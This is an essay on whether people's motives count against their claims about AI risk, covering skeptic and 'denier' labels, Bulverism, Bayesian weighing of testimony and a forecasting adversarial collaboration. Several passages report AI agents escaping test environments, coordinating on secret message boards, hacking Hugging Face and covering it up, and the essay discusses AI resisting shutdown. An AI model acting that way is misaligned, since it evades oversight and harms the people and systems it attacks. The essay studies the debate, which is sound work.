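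The group says that none of this refutes the critics. Academics might be biased about AI in universities, but they also know more than most people about universities, and the only way to find out which matters more is to examine their arguments. The essay then examines the critics' arguments, and its answers don't depend on its claims about their motives. For instance, it responds to the charge that chatbots are ruining the environment by calculating that a year of heavy use emits about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with 14 tonnes for everything the average American does.

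Kumar and colleagues didn't measure anyone's anxiety, so their diagnosis rests mainly on their own experience. They do note that intellectuals used to defend remixing and file sharing against strict copyright, but many now call training an AI on published work theft. The change is suspicious because their interests changed too. But the essay doesn't show that the same individuals held both views, and someone could consistently defend a teenager copying songs and object to a company copying millions of books.

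The essay is also about people who call AI useless, destructive or built on theft, and it lists human extinction among the better reasons for concern. Anyone using the essay against people who doubt that AI could cause extinction would have to explain why an illustrator threatened by AI would play down its power, when the illustrator has just as much reason to exaggerate it.

Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, describes two related diagnoses by Richard Susskind, who writes about technology and the professions. "Not Us Thinking" is the habit of supposing that AI will transform every profession except one's own. "Irrational rejectionism" is dismissing AI systems without trying them. Susskind reports meeting people who criticized ChatGPT and then, after a few questions, turned out never to have used it. This second diagnosis is one of the easier ones to check, because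 a critic can ask people whether they have used the system. But it identifies a gap in their knowledge rather than a motive, and an hour with a chatbot might fill that gap.

### Fear of looking foolish

PauseAI says that people often laugh when they first hear about extinction from AI, as reporters did when someone first raised it at the White House, and that this discourages others from mentioning it. Jeff Clune, an AI researcher, said it had been "almost dangerous from a career perspective" to admit to being worried. Yampolskiy reports that senior researchers contacted him and his co-authors about a paper on deliberately harmful AI because they worried about its effect on research funding. He also collected names that critics have called safety researchers, including "fearmongers", "AI weenies" and believers in a "nerd Apocalypse".

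This is decent evidence that some people kept quiet. It explains why a worried person might not speak, but it doesn't explain why someone else isn't worried. If many researchers were hiding their fears, public statements would understate how concerned the field was, and an anonymous survey would be a better guide than a list of signatures.

The subject has become easier to raise. Fortune reports that Coxon's post got 100 million views, while a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, got 6.1 million. Futrelle notes that the weekend after Coxon's post, two more researchers, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, said they were leaving to join METR and gave similar warnings. If fear of ridicule had been holding many people back, more such announcements should have followed Coxon's post, but two are too few to show much.

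Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* reports that some skeptics, too, have suffered severe career consequences for resisting hype that their colleagues embraced. Whether it is embarrassing to doubt the danger seems to depend a lot on where someone works.

### How skeptics became "deniers"

Yampolskiy says he first used the term "AI risk denier" in a 2015 paper. In 2021 he defined denial as "dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk", adapting language from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial. He called it "pure denialism" to deny that existing AI systems carry risks, but considered doubt about the danger of superintelligence only skepticism, because the evidence was weaker and nobody could test a system that didn't exist yet. Later writers mostly dropped this distinction.

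Yampolskiy's definition of a denier depends on a consensus, and the one he describes is mainly among AI safety researchers, who are more likely than most to think that AI is unsafe. In 2009, a panel assembled by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence was skeptical overall about both an "intelligence explosion" and a large-scale loss of control. Yampolskiy quotes its conclusion but doesn't treat it as binding. When skeptics say that most AI researchers aren't worried, he disputes the claim and adds that facts aren't decided by vote. That reply is reasonable, but it means he can't use a consensus to decide who is a denier.

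Yampolskiy calls skeptics smart and ethical and answers dozens of their objections, so his paper does much more than psychologize them. But he also says it is difficult for a "sharp mind" to study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. On that view, an opponent who has read the literature and still disagrees must be less sharp or less honest than they seem.

### Casey Newton and the "phony comforts"

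The technology journalist Casey Newton divided critics of AI into two camps in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (Platformer, 5 December 2024). The first, mostly outsiders, thinks AI "is fake and sucks". The second, mostly people who build or study it, thinks AI is "real and dangerous". Newton agreed with the second camp and feared that the first would go on taking "a kind of phony comfort" in the idea that AI would soon disappear.

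Most of the article is evidence rather than diagnosis. Newton pointed out that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users and that GPT-4 could answer all the questions the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had used to expose the failures of earlier models. Marcus told him that companies train their models on published examples and that the models still fail on slight variations. Newton made Marcus the main representative of the first camp but conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly".

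Marcus replied the next day, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, that skepticism was neither fun nor comforting. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others had ridiculed him, and their followers had sent him hate mail. Few skeptics comfort anyone, he wrote, because they spend their time documenting risks. A stupid AI can also be dangerous, for example if someone uses it to write propaganda. Marcus expected AI to match human intelligence eventually, but not soon and not just by making language models bigger. He wanted governments to prepare immediately in case he was wrong, because he "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". Although Newton had accused him of false comfort, the two broadly agreed about what to do.

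The education writer Benjamin Riley objected to the two camps. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024), he sorted skeptics into eight groups, plus Marcus, who fits several. They include cognitive scientists who doubt that language models can reason, teachers who worry that students will stop thinking, and researchers who like AI but reject talk of doom. Riley asked whether each group thought AI was fake or that it sucked, and answered "kind of" only for a group of anti-industry commentators he called neo-Luddites. When he pressed Newton to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named only two, both from that group. Riley's list is also one insider's impression, as he says himself, but the programmer Simon Willison, who is on it, wrote that his category "sounds right to me".

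By the second round, the argument had become more personal, and both sides were explaining each other's motives. Newton defended his framing and accused some critics of intellectual dishonesty. Marcus, in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, returned the accusation, called Newton a cheerleader for the industry and quoted the writer Ed Zitron, who suggested that Newton repeats what Mark Zuckerberg says to keep his access.

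Marcus's article also predicted that progress was slowing down, which now looks wrong. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman cites METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete on its own, based on the time a skilled person would need. This rose from 40 minutes in 2024 to 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. Marcus had hedged by telling Newton that AI would certainly improve, probably through something beyond more data and computing power. But a bad forecast isn't evidence of denial. In his article, Marcus also admitted that he had been wrong about how quickly AI would pass the Winograd schemas, a test of common-sense reading, and one wouldn't expect that from somebody avoiding unwelcome facts.

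### From AI's abilities to its accidents

Other writers soon used the word that Newton had avoided in 2024. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk describes three kinds of denial in the press: articles that call AI incompetent, articles that call it a "stochastic parrot" that only repeats patterns in text, and articles that expect it to have little economic effect. He dismisses them all as "cope", slang for a comforting self-deception. But the third kind includes forecasts by distinguished economists, and a forecast of modest effects isn't a refusal to accept a fact. Mounk also admits that he finds it hard to act on his own conviction that AI is important. His admission is good evidence that people can fail to absorb an idea they accept, but it doesn't explain why others reject it.

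The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman went further in mid-2026 and included his own side, writing of the left that "the deniers are us". He compares skeptics to climate deniers who retreat from one position to the next. In his account, they first said that AI could only imitate, then that it would never reason, then that no serious business used it, and then that the whole industry was a bubble. This pattern would be damning in one person who never changed their conclusion, but Bregman attributes it to skeptics in general, and different people may have made each claim. People also ought to give up claims that turn out to be false.

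When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its escaped agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, some people dismissed the news as marketing and said to "follow the money". Newton, who this time used the word "denialism", replied in Platformer that climate deniers say the same about scientists. He granted that OpenAI might gain a little from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' capability, but doubted that this gain outweighed the risk of a model it couldn't control.

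The headline of Futrelle's Nation article, which refers to "AI Risk Deniers," uses the word "deniers" in a stronger sense, because there was now an event to deny. These people also shrugged off the reports of an attack. An investigation had found that about 1,200 agents coordinated it on secret message boards and tried to cover it up. Futrelle separates those who dismissed this from skeptics who doubted that AI would soon take over but saw that criminals could direct a similar swarm at a water treatment plant. The Nation had also published the opposing view. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* lists it among four left-wing publications that had settled on the view that AI is glorified autocomplete, and quotes it comparing what AI knows to what a calculator knows.

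Some writers make a similar point by refusing to call an opponent a skeptic. Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who complains that Zitron doubts AI's usefulness, revenue, adoption and much else all at once, until nobody can tell which doubts are plausible. Readers can check this criticism of his reasoning against what he has written. Piper also says that pretending not to know how people use AI is "just lying to your audience", an accusation of dishonesty that is harder to verify.

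### The reasons skeptics give

Skeptics have arguments that these diagnoses don't answer, such as the long record of failed predictions of doom. deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, adds that each new prophet claims to be smarter than the earlier ones, who made the same claim. PauseAI concedes that every such prediction has failed, but points out that nobody could observe an extinction in advance. Anyone alive to examine the record would find only failures, and the record is less useful for judging new evidence about a particular technology. deBoer also psychologizes, attributing the excitement about AI to unhappiness with modern life and a natural tendency to think one's own time is the most important.

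Marcus's main objection in September 2026 was that nobody had properly explained how AI would kill everyone. Even a machine that was far more intelligent than people, wanted to take over and couldn't be unplugged would still have to find and kill every human being, many of whom would be fighting back. Marcus thought the best attempt to explain this was in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he found that part of the book weak. He also thought people who predict extinction knew very little about how wars work. A common reply is that a beginner at chess can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it. That is fair if AI's advantage would be as large and decisive as a grandmaster's, which is part of what Marcus doubts.

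The reply also makes the prediction harder to test, which is another common complaint. The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio prefers to judge AI systems by their technical abilities and actual uses. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) compares attending a conference on the dangers of advanced AI to attending a service for someone else's religion, because so many people there firmly believed in threats they had only imagined. Yampolskiy had conceded a similar point when he wrote that nobody can test the safety of a superintelligence that doesn't exist.

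The Hugging Face attack tested part of the prediction and showed that AI agents could escape, cooperate and hide what they had done. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) accepts that agents broke out of their test environments in three major incidents, but argues that calling them "rogue" treats software like a person and obscures other important issues.

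## Whether a motive can count against a claim

Suppose each side is right about the other's motives, so that AI companies warn of extinction to impress investors and skeptics doubt the danger because it frightens them. It isn't obvious whether these motives are evidence about the danger. One view is that they aren't, because a claim is true or false whatever people's reasons for making it. The other is that they are, because most people can't check the claim themselves and have to judge it partly by who is making it.

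### Lewis and the bank balance

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, defended the first view in an essay from the 1940s. He invented Ezekiel Bulver, who at five heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answered, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that instead of refuting an opponent, one can assume the opponent is wrong and explain why he made the mistake. Lewis called this Bulverism and said he saw it in every political argument.

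Lewis asked readers to imagine that he had done his accounts and believed he had a large bank balance. Someone who suspected wishful thinking would have to check the arithmetic, because studying his state of mind couldn't show whether he was right. His wishes would be relevant only if the arithmetic was wrong, when they might explain the mistake. Lewis objected to psychological explanations of error only when people offered them before finding the error.

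Lewis's main targets were Freudians and Marxists, who traced beliefs to complexes and class interests. If all beliefs were tainted in this way, he argued, then so were Freudianism and Marxism. If only some were, people needed a way to identify them, and showing that a belief matched the believer's wishes wasn't enough, because some things people wish for are true. Lewis also noticed that anyone can accuse an opponent of having a motive. A comfortable Victorian parson had a motive for telling poor workers that heaven would reward them, and a modern unbeliever has a motive for hoping that nobody will judge him after death. Both motives would exist whether or not Christianity was true. Similarly, an AI company would like investors to think its product is immensely powerful, and a frightened person would like the danger to be imaginary, whether or not these things are true.

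Judging a claim by its origin is called the genetic fallacy. The related *ad hominem* is a reply that attacks the speaker. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, describes the three types that introductory textbooks usually condemn. The abusive type attacks someone's character or intellect, such as by calling safety researchers "AI weenies". The circumstantial type attributes the person's position to self-interest or dogma, as the marketing theory does. The third, *tu quoque* ("you too"), answers a criticism by pointing out that the critic does the same. Anthropic invites this reply whenever its chief executive calls for slower development while the company keeps building new models. Lewis wrote elsewhere that only a fool would ignore a doctor's warning about alcohol because the doctor drank too much. The drinking might make a patient wonder whether the doctor believed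 the warning, but it wouldn't make alcohol any safer.

Scott Alexander recommended a similar rule in his Slate Star Codex post *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019). He argued that telling opponents they are biased is at least as likely to entrench biases as to remove them, and is less useful than discussing the subject itself. Most people already know the obvious facts about themselves that might bias them. When someone suggests that Alexander holds an opinion because he grew up in a liberal Jewish environment, he can re-examine it, but if it still seems right, he has no idea what to do next.

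### When listeners can't do the sum

Few people can check claims about AI the way Lewis's doubter could check his bank balance. Someone who reads Evan Hubinger's warning has not seen Anthropic's unreleased models and may lack the training to interpret them. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, points out that most of what people believe comes from others. No one could accept everything others say without contradicting themselves, or ever finish checking it all. Deciding that a source is biased is a quick way to narrow down what to consider.

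Ballantyne calls this debunking, and describes it as a step from "this thinker is biased about the question" to "I should put less confidence in what this thinker reports about it". He uses an example from the philosopher David Christensen, set at a music contest for high-school students. A listener thinks Kirsten played much better than Aksel, but the man in the next seat, who turns out to be Aksel's father, thinks the opposite. The listener can discount the father's opinion without claiming to be a better judge of music. But if the father also judges such contests for a living and has trained himself not to favour his own students, his opinion may be worth as much as anyone's. Ballantyne thinks people rarely look for such evidence of reliability in someone they disagree with.

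According to Scientific American, the philosopher Douglas Walton also thought that attacks on the speaker, though usually fallacious, could be legitimate when the person's character had some bearing on the point. *Formalization of the Ad Hominem Argumentation Scheme* treats the circumstantial type as a "defeasible" argument, which people can accept for now but should give up if they learn something that undermines it. It comes with critical questions for testing each case. If the charge is financial bias, one would want to know whether the speaker has the interest, whether it is large enough to matter, and whether the speaker is asking to be believed or offering evidence that others can check.

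Other attacks are about whether someone is in a position to speak at all. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, discuss replies that cite an opponent's situation to show that it is inappropriate for that person to take a particular view. A billionaire who tells office workers not to worry about losing their jobs to AI will probably get a reply like this. The workers may be right to resent the advice, but it could still be correct.

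*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, is the best-known case for considering the source of a claim. It describes how the tobacco industry, and later opponents of environmental regulation, used a small number of scientists to make largely settled questions look open. A newspaper reader in the 1960s couldn't repeat the studies linking smoking to cancer, but would have benefited from knowing who was funding the scientists who disputed them.

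Ballantyne agrees that people can reasonably discount climate researchers funded by the oil industry, but thinks most disputes are harder. He rejects the reasoning "I am right, so my well-informed opponent is wrong, so my opponent must be biased", because anyone could use it to dismiss any opponent. Christensen proposes a stricter test, in which the reason for discounting someone's opinion must not depend on one's own answer to the disputed question.

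Several diagnoses in the AI debate fail Christensen's test. PauseAI interprets ridicule and disbelief as denial, but they are denial only if the danger is real. The marketing theory is most convincing to people who already think the warnings are absurd and want to know why anyone would issue them. By contrast, people can verify a shareholding in Anthropic or a payment from a lobbying group without first deciding whether AI is dangerous.

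### A worked example

The two views are compatible because a speaker's motives matter to testimony in a way that they don't to argument. When Geoffrey Hinton says that extinction is more than 10% likely, he is giving testimony, and listeners who believe him are relying on his judgment. When Gary Marcus points out that an AI would have to find and kill every human being, he is giving an argument, which would be just as good or bad if it came from an anonymous pamphlet.

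Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much they matter. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, and then an expert warns about it. If the expert would issue the warning with probability *r* when the danger is real and *f* when it isn't, the listener's new estimate should be:

P(real, given the warning) = (0.1 × *r*) ÷ (0.1 × *r* + 0.9 × *f*)

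In this example, 100 of 1,000 possible dangers are real. An expert with no stake in the matter warns about 90 of the real ones but also raises 270 false alarms, so 90 of the 360 warnings, or 25%, are correct. The table compares this expert with one who profits from warning people and one who loses by it. The probabilities are invented.

| Expert | Chance of warning if real (*r*) | Chance of warning if not (*f*) | Correct warnings | False alarms | New estimate |
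|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.9 | 0.3 | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| Profits from warning | 0.9 | 0.8 | 90 | 720 | 11% |
| Loses by warning | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50 | 45 | 53% |

The first two experts are equally likely to warn people about a real danger. The second expert's warning is less informative because someone who profits from warning people is nearly as likely to do it when nothing is wrong. The third expert often stays quiet about real dangers but hardly ever raises a false alarm, so this expert's warning is the most persuasive of the three. Jacob Coxon, who gave up a job at Anthropic, looks more like the third expert than the second, although resigning also made him famous.

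Suppose the listener takes an expert to be disinterested and later discovers that the expert profits from the warning. The estimate should fall from 25% to 11%, because the listener has lost most of the reason for having raised it. The discovery isn't evidence that the danger is unreal, though it can feel that way. Even if the expert would have issued the warning no matter what, so that *r* and *f* are equal, the estimate only returns to 10%. To push it below 10%, a critic would have to show that the expert is *more* likely to warn people when there is no danger than when there is, and greed and vanity don't usually have that effect.

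Discrediting one witness also doesn't weaken the testimony of the others. If two disinterested experts reach the same conclusion independently, the estimate rises to 50%, and a third who profits from the warning raises it only to about 53%. A critic who exposes the third therefore achieves very little. But if the second expert was repeating the first, their warnings count as one, and the estimate should stay near 25%. So a critic of the letters and statements on AI risk might do better to ask how many signatories formed their opinions independently than how many own stock.

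An expert's silence is also evidence, and motives affect it in the same way. Using the numbers in the table, a listener should lower their estimate from 10% to under 2% when a disinterested expert says nothing, but only to between 5% and 6% when the expert would lose by speaking. If Jeff Clune was right that admitting worry was once dangerous for a researcher's career, other researchers' silence in those years was only weak evidence that they weren't worried.

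An expert's motives matter less when others can check the argument. Suppose the expert who profits also publishes evidence that is four times as likely to exist if the danger is real as if it isn't. Anyone who finds the evidence sound should raise their probability that the danger is real from 10% to about 31%, whoever published it. The expert's motives are still a reason to ask what evidence is missing. Ballantyne makes this point about trials, where a juror may discount even an honest expert witness because a lawyer chose the witness.

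In practice, argument and testimony are often mixed. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack published an argument, but most readers have to trust them about what the logs contained. The result in the second row of the table also depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If the expert who profits would raise a false alarm with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8, the warning should raise the estimate to 17% instead of 11%. Nobody has measured this probability for AI executives, so critics can choose whichever figure suits them.

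### Everyone has something at stake

Alexander pointed out that people could accuse him of a conservative bias because he is a well-off white man, or of a liberal bias because he is an atheist psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. He also gave the example that supporters of colonizing the moon might have watched too much science fiction or work for Boeing, and opponents might be Luddites. Some of these supposed biases are just other names for the opinions they are meant to explain. For example, saying that people want to regulate technology companies because of "anti-tech populism" may mean little more than that they want to regulate them.

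Money could bias either side of the AI debate. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work, wrote an essay against the extinction argument. In an online discussion of the essay, one commenter found it hard to trust people whose business depended on speeding up AI. Another replied that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Nate Soares $235,000, and that its donations would probably dry up if the two men stopped predicting doom. Others said that both could earn similar amounts elsewhere, while Mechanize's founders could become billionaires.

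Matthew Barnett, one of those founders, agreed that he stood to profit far more than Yudkowsky, but said that he had argued against the case for AI risk for years before he had a company, and that people's social circles influence them more than money does. Yudkowsky described a one-off gift of cryptocurrency, which he understood was partly meant to let him feel free to change his mind. It is unusual for someone to try to remove a motive instead of just complaining about it, though a gift can't remove the wish to have been right.

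Status and friendships are harder to quantify. Many people in effective altruism have an employer, a partner and most of their friends in the movement, so they could lose a lot by deciding that AI isn't very dangerous. A humanities professor who came to admire chatbots might lose friends too. Some people also have conflicting motives. Many who fear AI are enthusiastic about technology and hope that a safe version would cure diseases, so they have a reason to want the danger to be small. Kumar and colleagues attribute wishful thinking to executives as well as critics, writing of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei that "they've simply drunk their own Kool-Aid".

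These motives don't necessarily cancel out. One person may have much more at stake than another, as Barnett conceded. But a listener who discounts only one side will make a systematic mistake. Someone who ignores Amodei's warnings because Anthropic might benefit from them should also put little weight on reassurance from Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips. (People tend to notice bias more readily in others than in themselves, which makes this kind of consistency difficult.)

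Having a stake can also make someone better informed. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander lists debates in which one party is much more affected than the other, such as a teacher and a plumber debating teachers' pay, or a tobacco executive and a scientist debating cigarettes. In another example, King Edward and a Jew debate whether to expel the Jews from England, and it would be perverse to trust the king more because he had less to lose. Alexander could not find a clear rule for when to trust the affected party more or less, and suspected that people choose whichever answer suits their side. Employees of AI companies are a difficult case because they have both the most money at stake and the best access to the newest models.

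### Who bothers to write criticism

In 2024, titotal, a blogger skeptical of AI extinction risk, wrote that motives also affect who joins a debate and how much work they put in, so one side can have better advocates even if its position is wrong. The blogger called this a motivation gap.

titotal compares it to religion. Evangelical Christians who believe that souls are at stake have a good reason to knock on doors, print brochures and prepare replies to every objection. Most atheists have no comparable reason to spread atheism, so the ones who do are disproportionately people with a grudge or a taste for mockery. Someone who compared the polite missionaries with an angry internet forum might conclude that God exists, but the contrast would look the same whether God existed or not.

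People who think AI could kill everyone have a strong reason to campaign, and titotal estimated that AI safety had about half a billion dollars in funding and hundreds of full-time staff. People who hear the argument and reject it usually go back to whatever they were doing. Those who do write long criticisms tend to be angry at the movement, dislike its leaders, oppose its politics or enjoy making fun of it, so their articles are often hostile or careless. A worried reader who finds only weak rebuttals may take this as a sign that the case for danger is strong, even though the critics with the best arguments may have chosen to spend their time on other things.

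titotal was careful not to claim that the less motivated side is usually right. Scientists who warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer cared more than the people who shrugged, and they were correct. One reader objected that the authors of careful research and the authors of nasty articles are different kinds of people, so that paying the latter wouldn't turn them into the former. The reader added that much of the early work on AI risk came from people who lost money and status by doing it. This is a fair objection to the idea that effort depends mainly on pay, but it doesn't undermine the claim that people who see no emergency are less likely to spend years writing about one.

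The gap has also narrowed since 2024. titotal knew of almost no organisations dedicated to doubting extinction risk, but predicted that companies might fund such work if regulation threatened their profits, as fossil-fuel companies had done. Model Republic traced payments to influencers that fit this prediction, although attack posts on X don't supply the careful criticism that titotal found lacking.

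titotal suggests asking how strong the weaker-looking case would be if it had a hundred full-time advocates as well. It's a hard thing to imagine, so another option is to pay people who had no prior interest in the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events, and their estimates of the danger were much lower than those of the people already worried about it. Paying them reduced the effect of self-selection, but it couldn't show that skill at forecasting elections and wars carries over to an event without precedent.

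### The cost of saying nothing

A strict rule against discussing motives would cause problems of its own. If a listener believes an expert is disinterested and a critic knows otherwise, the critic's silence leaves the listener's estimate at 25% when it should be 11%. A convention against mentioning funding would have benefited tobacco companies. Critics who privately think an opponent is fooling themselves may also pretend to weigh arguments they have already discounted. One commenter on LessWrong, who had spent years studying cognitive biases and thought motivated reasoning was everywhere, worried that keeping quiet about it distorts public discussion. The commenter also recognised that accusing only one side can polarize people, and suggested always mentioning the motives on one's own side too.

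Slate Star Codex gives some exceptions to its general warning. It is fair to mention a bias that would be surprising news, such as that a drug's seller ran the study of it. It is also fair if someone can measure the bias or point to a less biased source. A close friend can raise the subject in private, and people should always look for biases in themselves. The payments that Model Republic found clearly count as surprising news. "You are in denial" offers no surprising news, measurement or less biased source, though it might still be worth hearing from a friend.

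One reader of the essay proposed telling people what they may have missed instead of why they missed it. The reader gave the example of a white Christian who defends Israel's military conduct. This person would probably ignore someone who attributed the view to their background, but might read a humanitarian organisation's report if someone suggested that their usual sources had left something out. Similarly, a critic of Anthropic's warnings could name the independent tests the company hasn't allowed, which would be useful to know whether or not Anthropic's motives were good.

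Institutions sometimes deal with bias without anyone having to prove it. Ballantyne mentions journal editors and department chairs who recuse themselves from decisions in which they have an interest. He thinks intellectual life needs something similar, though he isn't sure how it would work. Kumar and colleagues took another approach and wrote their essay as an adversarial collaboration between people whose views of AI ranged from cautious optimism to extreme worry. People with different biases can catch some of each other's mistakes, though the collaborators didn't expect to get rid of their biases.

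## What the disagreement about AI risk turns on

If fear, money or group loyalty were the main reason people disagree about AI risk, skeptics would probably misdescribe the case for danger or avoid reading it, and people worried about AI would probably be unable to say what evidence would reassure them. Researchers have checked this by having the two groups argue with each other for two months and by analyzing what prominent people said on a podcast.

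### Two months of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. The institute recruited 11 skeptics, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and 11 concerned participants, whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them. The project defined "existential catastrophe" as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

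Participants debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each of them had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarize that person's views and then look for evidence that would change either person's mind. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute also gave the skeptics a reading list on AI risk and three question sessions with experts on the subject, so the concerned participants had more opportunity to persuade than the skeptics did.

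Neither group persuaded the other. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
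| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the fall in the concerned group's forecast from 25% to 20% owed little to the skeptics. Six of the concerned lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. Five skeptics raised their forecasts for reasons other than a typing error and four lowered theirs, and the skeptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

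These figures don't fit some of the diagnoses well. People in denial about AI would hardly give a 90% chance to machines that outperform humans at nearly all cognitive work, or a 30% chance to a disaster within a thousand years. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Someone who believes the denial theory could still answer that 2450 is comfortably far away. The concerned participants also didn't sound much like a cult repeating its leader's numbers, since their first forecasts ranged from 4% to 65% and several fell in response to good news. But the institute picked all 22 people partly for being collaborative, and they may be more open-minded than the people who argue about AI on X.

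### Whether they understood each other

Skeptics may disagree because they haven't absorbed the arguments for AI risk. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with concepts like this. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who are already worried read about them.

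The 2023 project is evidence against the first explanation, at least for people like its participants. After it ended, Rosenberg and colleagues asked all the participants for the best arguments on both sides. The concerned participants accurately reported that skeptics thought extinction needed many things to go wrong, that killing everyone was hard, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. The skeptics reported that the concerned group thought progress was fast, that nobody knew how to make AI reliably share human goals, and that competition would make companies careless. The skeptics also knew about instrumental convergence, and most still put the danger well below 1%.

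The skeptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that *survival* would also need many things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a shorter account on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the omission. It matters because the two groups started from opposite defaults. Each extra step in a story about extinction makes the story less likely if survival is the default, but if the default is catastrophe once AI far surpasses people, survival becomes less likely with every extra safeguard that has to work.

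### What would change their minds

The project's main aim was to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would shift people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100. Participants and staff suggested about 250 ideas. The institute turned the best ones into forecasting questions and asked participants to estimate how likely each event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

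Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly informative crux. A skeptic puts the danger at 1% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happened, the skeptic would go up to 3.37%. To be consistent, the skeptic must then go down to about 0.41% if it doesn't happen, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out at the present one:

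0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the skeptics, who wanted real demonstrations rather than theory. Years without one would make the concerned participants a little less worried. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

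Some of this apparent stubbornness is arithmetic, because anyone who is very confident must expect to stay that way. A person who puts the danger at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The groups were also waiting for different evidence. The concerned cared most about whether research on controlling AI succeeded, while the skeptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI systems that sought power in harmful ways.

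The researchers found broader differences in outlook behind the forecasts. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than skeptics did, who thought such arguments were a bad guide to the future.

Forum readers disagreed about how to interpret that last difference. One suspected special pleading if the concerned trust long arguments about AI but not about other subjects. Another offered a non-psychological explanation for the length, which was that people who predict a break with history have to explain why it will happen, while people who expect continuity can just point to the past.

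### What has happened since

The forecasts are more than three years old, and AI has advanced much faster than many of the participants' peers expected. The institute recruited its skeptics from an earlier tournament, in which superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts predicted 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up to that tournament found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that had since occurred.

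These misses are a reason to trust the skeptics' dates less, particularly 2450, but they are weaker evidence about the rest of the dispute. Progress in most abilities was a weak crux in 2023 because both groups already expected very capable AI this century and disagreed about what it would do.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is more relevant, since skeptics had said that demonstrations would change their minds. But the METR question asks whether an AI can copy itself and resist being shut down, and escaping from a test environment doesn't prove that. Anyone who answered the question in 2023 could reasonably see the attack as a large step towards a "yes" but not yet a "yes".

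### Taking the arguments apart

Koçak and colleagues' analysis of the Lex Fridman podcast covers far more people, none of whom had agreed to be patient with an opponent. Two language models separately break each guest's case into premises, and a third merges their answers. The models then compare an optimist's case with a pessimist's to find the "root" of the disagreement, a conflict that doesn't follow from any earlier one. For instance, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that engineers can control AI's behaviour through design, while Roman Yampolskiy said that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. Their disagreement about extinction follows from that conflict.

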